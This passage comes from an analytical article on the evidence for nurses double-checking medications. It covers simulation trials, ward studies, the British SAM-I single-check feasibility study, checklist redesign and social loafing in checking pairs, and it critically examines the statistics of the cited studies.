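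The study also wasn't randomized. The hospital changed its policy after a serious error, when staff may already have been taking more care. The first year of single-checking overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have changed the mix of patients. The researchers adjusted deaths and length of stay for patients' demographics, but that can't remove every such difference.

Konwinski and colleagues had reported a better early result for single checks, with the error rate for drugs on the list falling from 1.21% to 0.78% in the first year. They didn't say how they counted these errors, and both rates are far higher than the one in the 2024 paper. The longer study supports only the weaker conclusion that the hospital saved several hours of nursing time a day without a noticeable increase in harm.

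### The British attempt to test it properly

According to the University of Hertfordshire, NHS England made it a national research priority in 2022 to find out whether double-checking reduces errors. NHS trusts have considerable freedom to change their double-checking rules. Halligan and colleagues report that the former nursing regulator and, more recently, the Royal College of Nursing said no regulation required a double-check except for medicines that need complex calculations.

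SAM-I is part of a five-year program that began in January 2025 and has about £2.3 million in public funding. The researchers first studied how nurses double-check and what might stop them from giving it up. They then worked with hospital staff to design a replacement. The next stage is the 12-month feasibility study on six wards or services that Fylan and colleagues describe in their June 2026 protocol. The study was due to start recruiting in September, and NIHR ARC Yorkshire and Humber's *SAM-I Feasibility Study* lists it as under way.

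Ward policy will make a single check the default, and the software will stop prompting for a second signature. Nurses will have constant access to reference tools such as the NHS guide to injectable medicines. Managers must commit to not blaming a nurse if something goes wrong during a single check, and wards will get regular feedback on errors, delays and time saved.

The policy will encourage newly qualified, temporary and agency nurses to use a "supported single check". The nurse prepares and checks the medicine alone but briefly discusses one specific part of it with a colleague, such as a difficult calculation. The colleague's time then goes to the part that worries the nurse. There is some support for this in the Sydney study, where doses that nurses chose to double-check had fewer errors. The method's weakness is that nurses must know what they are unsure about, and the nurse in Graban's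 story who put insulin into the furosemide syringe would have had no reason to ask.

The study excludes cancer and blood-disorder wards, which have their own checking procedures, and wards taking part in other studies that might affect how nurses check. It can include intensive care and children's wards. Staff on participating wards can decline to be observed or interviewed, but they can't opt out of the new procedure, according to *Safe Administration of Medicines* (2026), Bradford Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust's information sheet for staff. Patients can't opt out of the procedure either, although they can refuse the use of their data.

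Nurses don't all face the same risk when they lose the second signature. Halligan, Baxter and colleagues (2025) expect more anxiety among newly qualified nurses, nurses trained abroad and nurses from ethnic minorities, and note that minority nurses face more disciplinary action after incidents. Some nurses also find a colleague's check comforting because the two share responsibility. They could lose that comfort even if the number of errors stayed the same.

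If the feasibility study goes well, the researchers will run a randomized trial with a waiting list. Groups of staff and patients would switch to single checks at different times, so those still waiting could serve as a comparison. The trial would test for non-inferiority, meaning whether single-checking increases errors by no more than an agreed margin. The researchers will set that margin using the error rates they observe and two workshops, one with five or six health professionals and the other with five or six patients and members of the public.

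The choice of margin greatly affects the trial's size. If 10% of doses contain an error under either policy and the margin is two percentage points, a simple trial needs about 3,500 doses in each group to have an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority. With a margin of one point, it needs about 14,000. Randomizing whole wards or hospitals raises both numbers, because doses given on the same ward tend to resemble each other. A trial of this size could show whether errors rise much on average, but rare, catastrophic errors might still be too few to compare.

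In Australia, Westbrook's program has gone further in its conclusions. Macquarie University's announcement already describes the change as safe for children. UNSW's *Keeping kids safe in hospital* describes a program that will implement the change and assess it, which fits the evidence better.

### Theft, scanners and selective checks

Neither ISMP nor Westbrook wants a second nurse to check every child's medicine, though their language suggests a wider disagreement. ISMP's Canadian counterpart, which has warned that too many required checks may cause "checking fatigue", is a partner in Westbrook's program. ISMP and Westbrook differ over whether hospitals should still require a second person for a few tasks, such as programming a pump that delivers an opioid. The Michigan results weaken the case for that requirement, but the study could have missed a doubling of reported events, so it is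 a poor basis for abandoning checks on drugs that can kill with one mistake.

Opioids are another problem for the argument against routine double-checks, because hospitals double-check controlled drugs partly to stop staff from stealing them. A nurse watching for theft needs to stay close enough to see what the first nurse takes, gives and throws away, while an independent checker should avoid learning the first nurse's answer. Evidence that checkers miss errors when they already know that answer is therefore little help in judging whether such checks deter theft.

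A hospital could keep a witness for controlled drugs, to prevent theft, and drop the second dose calculation. The SAM-I protocol mentions this purpose but leaves each ward's list of affected medicines to be agreed. Westbrook was more cautious in an earlier article, Australian Pharmacist's *Double-checking does not always reduce medication errors*, where she advised pharmacists to keep following recommendations for independent double-checks until there was more evidence, particularly when dispensing controlled drugs.

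The Michigan nurses also had technology that other nurses may lack. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Checks Don’t Do It Again* (2024), a commentary on the study, notes that barcode scanning often serves as a second check and suggests that computers were probably also doing most of the dose calculations. If so, the hospital removed only one of its three safeguards. A ward without scanners would lose more of its protection, and the SAM-I package doesn't include scanners. Hospitals that have scanners may not have them everywhere. The commentary cites a death at Vanderbilt, where a nurse mistakenly gave a patient a paralyzing drug in an area without barcode scanning.

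Scanners can't replace every kind of check, because they compare the drug with the order, and the order may be wrong. In another case from the same commentary, a doctor ordered 100 units of insulin for a patient who should have had 10. The nurse scanned the drug and the patient's wristband, and the computer confirmed the patient, drug, dose and route. The nurse wondered whether 100 units made sense for this patient only after giving the injection. A test showed the patient's blood sugar had dropped, and the nurse gave glucose to correct it.

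## The case for redesigning the check

A third group of researchers thinks that the task each checker does matters more than the number of checkers. In the case of the 100-unit insulin dose, the scanner worked correctly, but nobody asked in time whether the order made sense.

Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020) argue that researchers can't establish whether double-checking works as long as the term covers several different activities. Their paper, *What are we doing when we double check?*, is a commentary on Koyama and colleagues' review.

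The name confuses hospital staff too. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, a study of 16 English hospital trusts, describes one trust where staff disagreed about what the second signature meant. Under the policy, it was meant to confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings. Nurses in a focus group thought it confirmed only the contents of the bag or syringe. If they acted on that belief, no second person was checking the pump.

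### Comparing, calculating and judging

Pfeiffer and colleagues define a check as a comparison of information from two sources, such as an order and a drug label. A double-check is the same comparison made twice, either by two people or by one person on two occasions. A machine can also make either comparison. Calculating a dose is a different activity because it generates new information. A plausibility review, in which a clinician uses their own knowledge to judge whether a treatment makes sense, is also a different activity.

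An invented example shows why the difference matters. A doctor orders intravenous insulin for a child at 0.1 units per kilogram per hour. The child weighs 40 kg and the syringe contains 1 unit per milliliter, so the pump should run at 4 ml an hour.

This check can be independent because the second nurse can calculate this rate without knowing the first nurse's answer, write down the result, and only then compare the two. If the first nurse misplaced a decimal point and got 40, the second nurse would not be influenced by that mistake.

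Next, the second nurse compares the agreed rate with the pump's display. Anyone who has just read "4" expects to see a 4, and may overlook the extra zero in "40". Pfeiffer and colleagues say a comparison can't be fully independent, because the nurse has to read one number before the other, so a good procedure can only weaken the expectation. They suggest reading the digits from right to left, which makes it harder to take in the number at a glance.

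Now suppose someone weighed the child in pounds and recorded the result as 88 kg. Both nurses independently calculate 8.8 ml an hour, the pump shows 8.8, and the child gets more than twice the intended dose. A nurse could catch this error by looking at the child and realizing the weight must be wrong. The nurse needs to know as much as possible about the patient to do this, so hiding information would only make the error harder to catch. Pfeiffer and colleagues conclude that independence is unimportant in a plausibility review, and that quiet and freedom from interruption matter more.

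They use the same distinction to reinterpret the emergency-care simulation in ISMP's list, where double-checks found wrong vials far more reliably than wrong doses. Nurses could find the wrong vial by comparing it with the order, but needed their own knowledge to spot the wrong dose.

### What a better checklist can do

ISMP's list also includes a 2010 simulation that tested a redesigned check with ten nurses from a Canadian outpatient chemotherapy unit. In that unit, a second nurse used a checklist to verify the settings on patients' portable infusion pumps.

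The unit had designed its checklist so that the second nurse would check independently, copying the settings from the pump before looking at the label or the order. But the form began with the total dose and the duration, which the pump didn't display, so nurses looked at the label or order first. They also routinely skipped an instruction at the top of the form to check the patient's armband.

The researchers wrote a new checklist that began with the pump settings, in the same sequence as the pump's screens. They made the armband check a separate item. They also added a reminder of the five rights and a stop sign to prompt nurses to consider whether the order made sense.

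Each nurse checked seven pumps with each checklist, and half of the nurses used the old one first. Actors playing some of the patients and a colleague interrupted the nurses with conversation.

| Planted error | Found with old checklist | Found with new checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 15% (3 of 20) | 80% (16 of 20) |
| Wrong pump setting | 85% (51 of 60) | 80% (48 of 60) |
| Label doesn't match order | 45% (9 of 20) | 60% (12 of 20) |
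| Order clinically inappropriate | 0% (0 of 30) | 0% (0 of 30) |

Only the improvement in catching wrong-patient errors was statistically significant. Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The paper reports 90% for pump errors with the old checklist, although 51 out of 60 is 85%. It also reports overall totals of 49 and 71 errors found with the old and new checklists, but the categories add up to 63 and 76. Based on the category counts, the new checklist caught a net 13 more errors, the same as its gain on wrong-patient errors.

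The armband result is good evidence for making checklist items specific. Nurses already had an instruction to check the armband, but they followed it far more often when it became a step in the checklist. The items for comparing the label with the order didn't specify which details to compare, and nurses found only about half of the mismatches. The more specific checklist didn't slow them down either. Checks took an average of 1 minute 55 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 16 seconds before, although the difference could be due to chance.

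The stop sign did not help. With none of the 30 errors found, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 10%, but even that would be poor for errors that can kill. The researchers suspected that people struggle to switch from matching numbers to judging whether a treatment is right.

The simulation can't show whether a second nurse is worthwhile, because both checklists were used with one. A nurse working alone might benefit just as much from the armband item. The pumps also had almost two errors each, far more than a nurse would see in normal work.

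Specific checklists have also helped people review radiotherapy plans generated by software. In *Development and validation of a checklist for use with automatically generated radiotherapy*, 75% of physicists with a tailored checklist noticed that the overall dose was too high or too low, compared with 25% of those without one. For another planted error, a mismatch between the prescription and the radiation reaching the target tissue, the checklist raised detection from 50% to 100% among physicists, but only from 0% to 17% among less experienced residents. People may still need experience to recognize an error even when a checklist tells them where to look.

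### Hiding the first result

The chemotherapy researchers expected nurses to find more pump errors if they read the pump before the order, but this didn't happen. The researchers concluded that the change had only moved the confirmation bias. A nurse who copied a wrong setting from the pump then expected to see the same number on the order.

Breast cancer screening provides much larger studies of hiding a first result. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and some centers hide the first reader's decision from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two arrangements using records of 1.1 million women. When the first reader wanted to call back a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader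 saw no problem, hiding the decision made almost no difference.

A third reader or a group settled disagreements. Centers that hid the first decision called back about two fewer women per 1,000, and 22.1% of the women they called back had cancer, compared with 20.6% at other centers. They didn't clearly find more cancers. Hiding the first decision may not explain the whole difference, because first readers, who had no earlier decision to see, also called back fewer women at these centers.

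Cooper and colleagues also describe a Dutch study in which any disagreement led to a callback. Hiding the first decision raised the share of cancers found from 76% to 83% but also produced more false alarms. The benefit of hiding a result therefore depends partly on what happens when the two people disagree, so a hospital that hides the first nurse's answer also needs a rule for disagreements.

Hiding the first person's opinion may matter most when the second person is junior. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied a Scottish service where second readers could choose to see the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than themselves. The researchers found no effect on cancer detection, but they studied only 11 readers and didn't know who had looked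 at the first opinion.

These studies are evidence against Pfeiffer and colleagues' claim that independence is unimportant for judgment. Reading a mammogram depends heavily on the reader's own knowledge, but seeing a colleague's opinion still influenced the result. A nurse who checks whether an order is plausible needs to see the dose and the patient's details, but doesn't need to know that a colleague has already approved the order.

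### Giving judgment its own time

ISMP wants staff to think critically during the double-check. Its template has 24 questions for intravenous drugs. Five compare the drug with the order, and many of the others require judgment, such as whether the dose suits the patient's age, weight and test results. Pfeiffer and colleagues would separate matching from judgment, so that nurses set expectations aside when they match numbers and use everything they know when they judge a treatment.

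The chemotherapy simulation supports separation, but the same Swiss group later found that nurses do exercise judgment during routine checks. *What do double-check routines actually detect?* (Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach, 2020) reports on 690 observed double-checks of chemotherapy in three hospitals. Nurses found 28 problems in 22 of those checks, or about one check in 31. Half of the problems were mismatches between the label and the order. Nurses found the other half by using their own knowledge, for example when an order listed the infusion rate for a first treatment but the patient was having the second.

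These nurses may have done better than those in the simulation because they knew the patients and the usual faults in the orders. But the observers recorded only the problems that nurses noticed, so the study can't show how many implausible orders they missed. It also didn't assess how many of the 28 problems could have harmed a patient.

Nurses who worked separately found 5.1 problems per 100 double-checks, compared with 3.7 for those who worked together. That difference could be due to chance.

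Three-quarters of the problems came from the order itself, so Pfeiffer and colleagues argue that hospitals should improve the orders instead of relying on nurses to correct them at the last stage. For the errors that remain, they suggest a separate plausibility review in a quiet place, such as a booth or an area marked with tape on the floor. They want researchers to compare a double-check with a single check plus a plausibility review. Such a trial would also interest Westbrook, because one nurse could do both the single check and the review.

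A separate review might have helped Felicity, the girl whose dalteparin order was ten times too high, because a reviewer who considered her weight could have questioned the dose.

### Leaving comparisons to machines

Scanners are well suited to comparisons because fatigue and expectation don't affect them. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* describes a Dutch interview study in which nurses said that electronic records and barcodes completed five of the seven steps in their double-check.

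Many nurses would still prefer a colleague's check to technology. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) surveyed 274 nurses in three Swiss hospitals. Only 34% thought technology such as barcode scanning would be better than human double-checks, and 92% thought double-checks were worth the resources they used. Nurses who had used scanners had less faith in double-checks. Most of the nurses (83%) were sure they would detect every important inconsistency, but the survey measured their confidence, which may not match their performance.

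### Can nurses follow the new design?

Even a well-designed check is useless if nurses don't do it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* covers 14 studies, only four of which tested ways to raise compliance.

| Setting | Main changes | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rehabilitation units, insulin | Training, posters, stickers for the second signature | 35% | 72% |
| US children's hospital, infusion pumps | Training, reminders, feedback, check added to the pause before a procedure | 0% | 90% |
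| Chinese hospital, high-alert drugs | Standard procedure, barcode tracking, audits | Not reported | 100% |
| Malaysian neonatal intensive care, dose calculations | Retraining, posters, written procedure | 79% | 5% |

None of the four showed that higher compliance reduced errors. The US children's hospital came closest: its new check caught four pump errors before they reached patients. The review does not give the number of procedures or the number of errors the check missed.

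The measurements also differed. The insulin study counted signatures, and the Chinese hospital relied on inspections and nursing records. In Malaysia, researchers watched nurses covertly, so their figures are a better guide to what nurses actually did. The researchers attributed the collapse mainly to a shortage of available second nurses and a reluctance to interrupt colleagues. More training could not solve these problems. Other proposals include individual feedback to counter social loafing and techniques borrowed from airline cockpits.

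Nurses' main objection is that a truly independent check is unworkable on a busy ward. In a survey of 48 nurses at a British children's hospital, 85% named interruptions as a barrier and 65% said a second nurse was often unavailable. Nurses in New Zealand said crowded medication rooms made it hard to check independently. At one of the 16 English trusts, the policy required a double-check at every stage from the cupboard to the bedside, but staff admitted this wasn't always practical. In *Double checking medicines*, an interview study, staff also described checking automatically and deferring to authority.

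Some nurses respond by deciding for themselves which checks matter. Van Stralen, van Eikenhorst and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating deviations and considerations in daily practice when double-checking high-risk medication administration* that most high-risk doses cause no incident even though compliance with double-checking is low. That experience can make a skipped check seem harmless, although it is weak evidence about rare, serious errors.

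In the Swiss survey, only 17% of nurses said there were times when a good double-check wasn't feasible. But many nurses think a good double-check is one that two people do together, so this doesn't show that they would find an independent check practical.

The redesign partly answers the objection, because it doesn't require independence at every step. At a British children's hospital, observers found that nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but independently calculated the dose less than a third of the time. A hospital could have the second nurse focus on that calculation and let scanners make most of the comparisons. The first nurse would still have to find a colleague, but for a shorter and more useful task.

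## Do two nurses find more planted errors than one?

The chemotherapy simulation couldn't show whether adding a second nurse helps. To test that, researchers have to randomly assign nurses to check alone or in pairs, and plant similar errors for both groups. Two simulations have done this, and pairs found more errors in both. In the larger one, pairs found 77.7% of the errors and nurses checking alone found 66.3%. That is a useful gain, but much smaller than two statistically independent checks should give.

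### The sepsis simulation

*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues, 2018) studied 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses treating a simulated adult patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers randomly assigned 21 pairs to give insulin, which hospital policy required two nurses to check, and 22 to give midazolam, a sedative that needed only a single check.

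The researchers planted two errors: a vial of the wrong drug, and a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, which a nurse could notice only by calculating the correct dose.

| Planted error | Found with single check | Found with double-check | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose for weight | 9% | 33% | 5.0 (0.90 to 27.7) |
| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% | 19.9 (1.0 to 408.5) |

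An odds ratio of 1 would mean the second nurse made no difference. The best estimates are far above 1, but the intervals are so wide that the size of the benefit is very uncertain. For the dose error, the percentages represent 2 of 22 pairs and 7 of 21, and chance could explain the difference. The study would have needed about 40 pairs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

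The vial result appears to rest on even fewer pairs. The published percentages, odds ratio and interval all match counts of 7 out of 13 and 11 out of 11, not groups of 22 and 21. In *Medication errors may be reduced by double-checking method*, a commentary for nurses, Berdot and Sabatier concluded that double-checking seems effective but called for studies with more statistical power.

The other main problem, which a larger sample would not have solved, is that the two groups gave different drugs. Nurses learn early that insulin is dangerous, and may check it more carefully whether or not a colleague is involved. But four of the 22 pairs assigned to single-checking double-checked anyway, which would tend to hide some of the benefit of double-checking.

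The drug may have mattered. If one nurse has a 9% chance of finding the dose error, two nurses working independently should find it about 17% of the time, but the pairs found it 33% of the time. For the wrong vial, the prediction is 79%, and the pairs found it every time. Two checkers normally do worse than independence predicts, so something besides the extra person may have helped, such as more caution with insulin. With so few pairs, it could also be luck.

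A second nurse sometimes made things worse. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, ISMP acknowledges that some inexperienced nurses in the simulation suspected an error but were talked out of acting on it by a more experienced second nurse. These cases count as misses in a tally of detected errors, even though one nurse in each pair was right.

ISMP nevertheless treats the study as support for double-checks, and the direction of both results favors them. But two-thirds of the pairs missed a wrong dose of insulin, one of the drugs ISMP most wants a second nurse to check.

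### The trial with 82 nurses

Westbrook's group accounted for differences between drugs in its 2026 trial, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* Each pair of nurses gave some sets of medicines with single checks and others with independent double-checks. The researchers randomized both the sets and the order, so the difficulty of the drugs should not have favored one method.

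Across 640 opportunities, nurses found 72.2% of the errors. They found 66.3% in single checks (95% confidence interval 60.9% to 71.4%) and 77.7% in independent double-checks (72.9% to 81.9%). A nurse alone missed about 34 of every 100 errors and a pair missed about 22, which is a third fewer.

The researchers report an 11% higher detection rate, a relative gain they calculated after adjusting for other differences between the checks. This is easy to confuse with the unadjusted difference between the two rates, which is 11.4 percentage points, or a relative gain of 17%. The confidence interval for the adjusted gain runs from 1% to 21%, so the trial gives fairly good evidence that independent double-checks help and much weaker evidence of how much.

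Double-checking also took an average of 4.96 minutes longer per set of medicines (2.10 to 7.83). That isn't comparable with the 6.4 minutes that observers timed in Sydney, which was for a single dose.

The benefit of the extra time depends on how common errors are. More than half of the doses in the simulation contained an error, so pairs found one additional error per 16 doses. If the same improvement applied on a ward where one dose in 10 contained an error, nurses would have to double-check about 88 doses to find one more. At the Sydney rate, that would take about nine hours of the second nurse's time.

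### How much the second nurse added

If two nurses each find 66.3% of errors and their misses are unrelated, the multiplication formula predicts that together they will find 88.6%. The pairs in the trial found far fewer. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. Even if nurses working alone truly found only 60.9%, the bottom of their interval, the formula would predict 84.7% for pairs, which is still above the top of the interval for pairs.

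A nurse alone missed 33.7% of errors and a pair missed 22.3%, so the second nurse seems to have caught about a third of the errors the first missed. If the two checks had been independent, the second nurse would have caught two-thirds. ISMP's example assumed a 95% catch rate, which cut errors from one dose in 10 to one in 200. A catch rate of one-third would leave errors in about one dose in 15.

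This calculation assumes that the first nurse in a pair checks as well as a nurse working alone. If the first nurse does worse, the second must have caught more than a third to bring the pair up to 77.7%.

The trial tested that assumption by comparing how each nurse performed alone and as the first checker in a pair. Nurses did somewhat worse as first checkers, which the researchers attribute to social loafing. In her May 2026 article, Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors in pairs than alone. This makes sense only if it refers to the first checker, because it would contradict the trial's main result if it referred to the pair. On that reading, a nurse alone finds about 66 of 100 errors. As first checker, the same nurse finds about 60, and the second checker finds another 18 (45% of those the first missed), for a total of 78.

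So the second checker may help more than the simple calculation suggests, while the first does some harm by making less effort. Laboratory studies cited in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* found a similar drop in effort when people monitored an automated system in pairs.

Loafing on this scale explains only part of the shortfall. If each nurse's detection rate dropped to 60% and their misses were otherwise unrelated, a pair would find 84% of errors, which accounts for a little under half of the gap between 88.6% and 77.7%.

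The rest may reflect that some errors are hard for everybody to find. Suppose any nurse has a 90% chance of finding each of the easiest two-thirds of the planted errors and a 20% chance of finding each of the others. One nurse will find 67% of all the errors. Two nurses who never influence each other will find 99% of the easy errors and 36% of the hard ones, or 78% overall. These invented figures almost exactly reproduce the trial's results without assuming any loafing or priming. In Douglass and colleagues' study, nurses checking alone found one of the two planted errors six times as often as the other, which suggests that differences this large are realistic.

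THERP's formula for high dependence gives nearly the same figure, 77.5%, but its weights are based on so little evidence that the match may be a coincidence.

### Newer and more experienced nurses

The overall figures hide a large difference between early-career nurses, defined in the study as those with less than five years of clinical experience, and the rest. The table's prediction for each group assumes that both nurses in a pair detect errors at that group's single-check rate. The last column assumes, as before, that the first checker does as well as a nurse alone.

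| Nurses | Found with single check | Found with independent double-check | Predicted if misses were unrelated | Share of first nurse's misses that the second caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% | 34% |
| Early career | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% | Below zero |
| Experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% | 52% |

Pairs of experienced nurses found almost as many planted errors as they would if the two nurses missed errors independently. The confidence interval for their detection rate (77.0% to 86.8%) includes the rate predicted under independence. Their adjusted gain from double-checking was 26%, with a confidence interval of 11% to 44%.

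Double-checking did not measurably improve detection among early-career nurses. Their detection rate was six percentage points lower in pairs than alone. After adjustment, the difference shrank to 2%, with an interval from a 14% loss to an 11% gain. The trial therefore doesn't show that double-checking harms newer nurses' performance, but it makes a large benefit unlikely.

The impossible entry in the last column means the assumption behind it is wrong for this group. A second checker can't reduce the number of errors already found, except by talking a colleague out of a correct suspicion. So if a pair finds fewer errors than one nurse alone, the first checker has probably done worse than usual.

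The researchers found just that. Early-career nurses detected 26% more errors when single-checking than when they were the first checker in a pair. If they found 73 of 100 errors alone, they would have found about 58 as first checkers, 15 fewer. The second nurse would then have found another nine, roughly a fifth of those remaining, bringing the pair's total to 67.

It isn't clear why newer nurses ease off more. They may trust a colleague's judgment more than their own, or expect the colleague to notice anything serious. They also found more errors alone than experienced nurses did, so their detection rate had more room to drop.

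The split by experience calls for some caution because it was a secondary analysis. The overall rates imply that early-career nurses accounted for only about three in 10 of the error opportunities, or roughly 200. But the difference between the two groups' adjusted gains is unlikely to be pure chance. A standard test that treats the groups as separate samples gives a *p*-value of about 0.007.

The trial suggests that a second check helps experienced nurses more than newly qualified ones. If the pattern is real, it is awkward for hospitals, because many people would expect the opposite. It doesn't mean that newer nurses should work without help, because the simulation tested a compulsory check of everything. In SAM-I's supported single check, a nurse who has asked a specific question has less reason to leave the checking to someone else.

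### Two readings of one trial

The researchers' conclusion is considerably more negative than their main result. They write that independent double-checking may be unsuitable as a universal safety strategy because its benefits are inconsistent, it takes a lot of resources and it is prone to social loafing. They suggest that hospitals might do better to strengthen nurses' ability to check alone. Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, repeated this conclusion in its online summary but did not mention that double-checks had found more errors overall.

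There is a good case for the negative reading. A hospital with a universal rule has to apply it to all its nurses, including those who gain nothing. The trial also tested double-checking at its best, because the researchers made sure that both nurses checked separately. According to Westbrook, the nurses overwhelmingly said that such checks weren't feasible on a busy ward and didn't resemble their normal practice. If so, 77.7% is closer to the best a hospital could achieve than to what it would get by writing the rule into its policy.

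A supporter of double-checks could argue that the comparison of detection rates across all nurses favored the double-check, and that this was a primary outcome, which researchers choose in advance so that they can't pick whichever result suits them. A third fewer missed errors would be a substantial improvement for a drug for which one mistake can be fatal. ISMP never proposed double-checking every drug, and a hospital could make time for five extra minutes on a few selected ones.

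The two readings are compatible. The trial supports ISMP's claim that a second independent checker finds more errors, though the effect was much smaller than ISMP's 95%. It also supports Westbrook on whether hospitals should require the check for every child's medicine, because an average gain of 11 percentage points has to be weighed against whatever else the second nurse could be doing. The trial did not test the suggestion that better training in single-checking would be more effective, because it had no group of nurses who received such training.

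### Working separately or together

Neither simulation can show that double-checks work because they are independent. Westbrook's group compared independent pairs with single nurses but didn't include primed pairs, who check together in the usual way, so primed pairs might have done equally well.

The same research group studied this in a laboratory. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 participants worked in pairs for 32 minutes, looking for trains on the wrong route. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, a study of phishing emails, describes a similar task in which odd- and even-numbered trains move along parallel tracks and each has to end at a terminal of the same type. The participant has seven seconds to decide whether to change a train's route.

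Pairs who checked independently were more accurate at identifying misrouted trains than pairs who collaborated. This experimental result directly supports ISMP's advice not to tell the second person what to expect, and it comes from a group whose leader wants to end routine double-checks.

The experiment also compared tasks that only required matching pieces of information with tasks that required combining and analyzing it. Participants were more accurate at matching, as the nurses in the chemotherapy simulation had been. The advantage of independence is an average over both types of task, so it doesn't show whether independence matters less for judgment, as Pfeiffer and colleagues argue. Interruptions had no measurable effect on performance, even though nurses often blame them for poor checks. But a brief interruption in a half-hour exercise is much less disruptive than being called away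 to another patient.

The rail experiment compared two kinds of pairs and had no one working alone, so it can't show whether adding a second person helps. Its result also doesn't easily apply to medicines, because a misrouted train is visible on the screen to both people, while a nurse may have to look in several places to find a wrong dose.

Studies outside health care that did compare pairs with individuals have been less favorable to pairs. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine of them in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, and none found that two people detected more errors than one. Two of the studies concerned aviation, three concerned chemical manufacturing, and four were psychology experiments on proofreading and searching for objects in images.

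Nine results showed no benefit, so it isn't safe to assume that a second person always helps. But counting them has the same weakness as ISMP's count of seven studies in favor. Most were only of fair quality, and a small study can easily miss an improvement of 11 percentage points. A simple experiment needs about 240 errors under each condition to reliably detect the difference between 66.3% and 77.7%, and more if each participant contributes several. The trial with 82 nurses had 640 in total. The results may also differ partly because the pairs worked differently. In much of the laboratory research, two people monitored the same system at the same time, while the nurses checked each medicine separately.

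## Do double-checks reduce errors in hospital practice?

In simulations, pairs of nurses find more planted errors than nurses working alone, but simulations can't show how many errors reach patients on a working ward. Results from wards are mixed. A trial published in 1992 found 29% fewer recorded errors when two nurses gave medicines instead of one. In a much more careful observational study in Sydney, required double-checks made no measurable difference, but only 1% of those checks were independent.

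### What the reviews mean by "insufficient evidence"

Alsulami and colleagues searched for studies up to October 2010 and found 16 relevant articles, most of which had asked staff for their opinions. They counted only three as quantitative. One was the chemotherapy simulation, which compared two checklists and had no nurses checking alone. Another came from the Glasgow children's hospital, where the pharmacy began double-checking drugs before dispensing them. Staff reported 18 dispensing errors in the 22 months before the change and 21 in the 43 months after it, or about ten a year before and six a year after. With so few errors, the drop could be due to chance. The reviewers concluded that there was not enough evidence "to either support or refute" double-checking.

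Koyama and colleagues searched for studies up to October 2018 and reviewed 13, of which they rated three as good. One of the three measured only compliance. The other two, the sepsis simulation and an observational study from Finland, measured errors. The reviewers again found the evidence insufficient.

The 13 studies were too few, too small or too flawed to show whether double-checks work. Showing that double-checks don't work would take a study large enough to rule out a worthwhile benefit, and none of them ruled one out.

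People, including the reviewers themselves, often confuse failing to detect a benefit with showing that there is none. In their abstract, Koyama and colleagues describe one of the good studies, the sepsis simulation, as showing no association between double-checking and errors. The estimated benefit in that study was large, but the study was too small to rule out chance. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a later review, goes further and cites Koyama and colleagues as having found that double-checking is not an effective intervention.

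Supporters of double-checks can overstate the same evidence. Some of the seven studies in the review that ISMP counted as favorable support double-checks only weakly, if at all. In a trial covering 5,238 insulin injections, the odds of an error were 28% lower with double-checking. But nurses in the double-check group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers looked for the other group's errors in patients' records. Self-reports miss many errors, so this difference could explain the result. The reduction also shrank to 15%, and was no longer statistically significant, after the researchers accounted for the same nurse giving many of the injections.

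In another of the seven, at 12 rural US hospitals, 9 of the 10 errors reached the patient when nurses double-checked, compared with 16 of 23 with single checks. These numbers are too small to count against double-checks, but they don't support them either. The two reviews disagree about the Australian hospital that switched to single checks. It had few error reports, and Alsulami and colleagues attribute more of them to the double-checking period, while Koyama and colleagues attribute more to the single-checking period.

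### Two ward studies that favor double-checks

Kruse and colleagues ran the 1992 trial on three wards of an Australian unit for older patients. It lasted 46 weeks and covered 129,234 doses of ordinary medicines that patients swallowed, inhaled or applied to the skin. Ward A used two nurses for the first 23 weeks and one nurse after that. Ward B did the reverse, and Ward C used two nurses throughout.

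The error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 doses with two nurses (95% confidence interval 1.69 to 2.55) and 2.98 with one (2.45 to 3.51). If the second nurse caused the difference, the wards had to double-check about 1,160 doses to avoid one error. At the trial's estimate of 17.1 extra nursing hours per 1,000 doses, that would take about 20 hours. Schwappach and colleagues report that Kruse and colleagues questioned whether such a small effect mattered clinically.

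Having the two wards switch in opposite directions was a good design. Error rates fell on all three wards during the study, perhaps because staff knew that someone was counting. That decline made single-checking look better than it was on Ward A and worse than it was on Ward B. However, only two wards switched, and the analysis ignored the tendency of one nurse's errors to resemble each other, so the confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

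A bigger problem is that the researchers counted errors from charts and incident reports. Observers who watched nurses in Sydney give low-risk medicines recorded more than 100 times as many errors per dose. The observers' broader definition of error explains some of the gap, but Kruse and colleagues must also have missed many errors. Nobody knows whether having a second nurse reduced those errors too.

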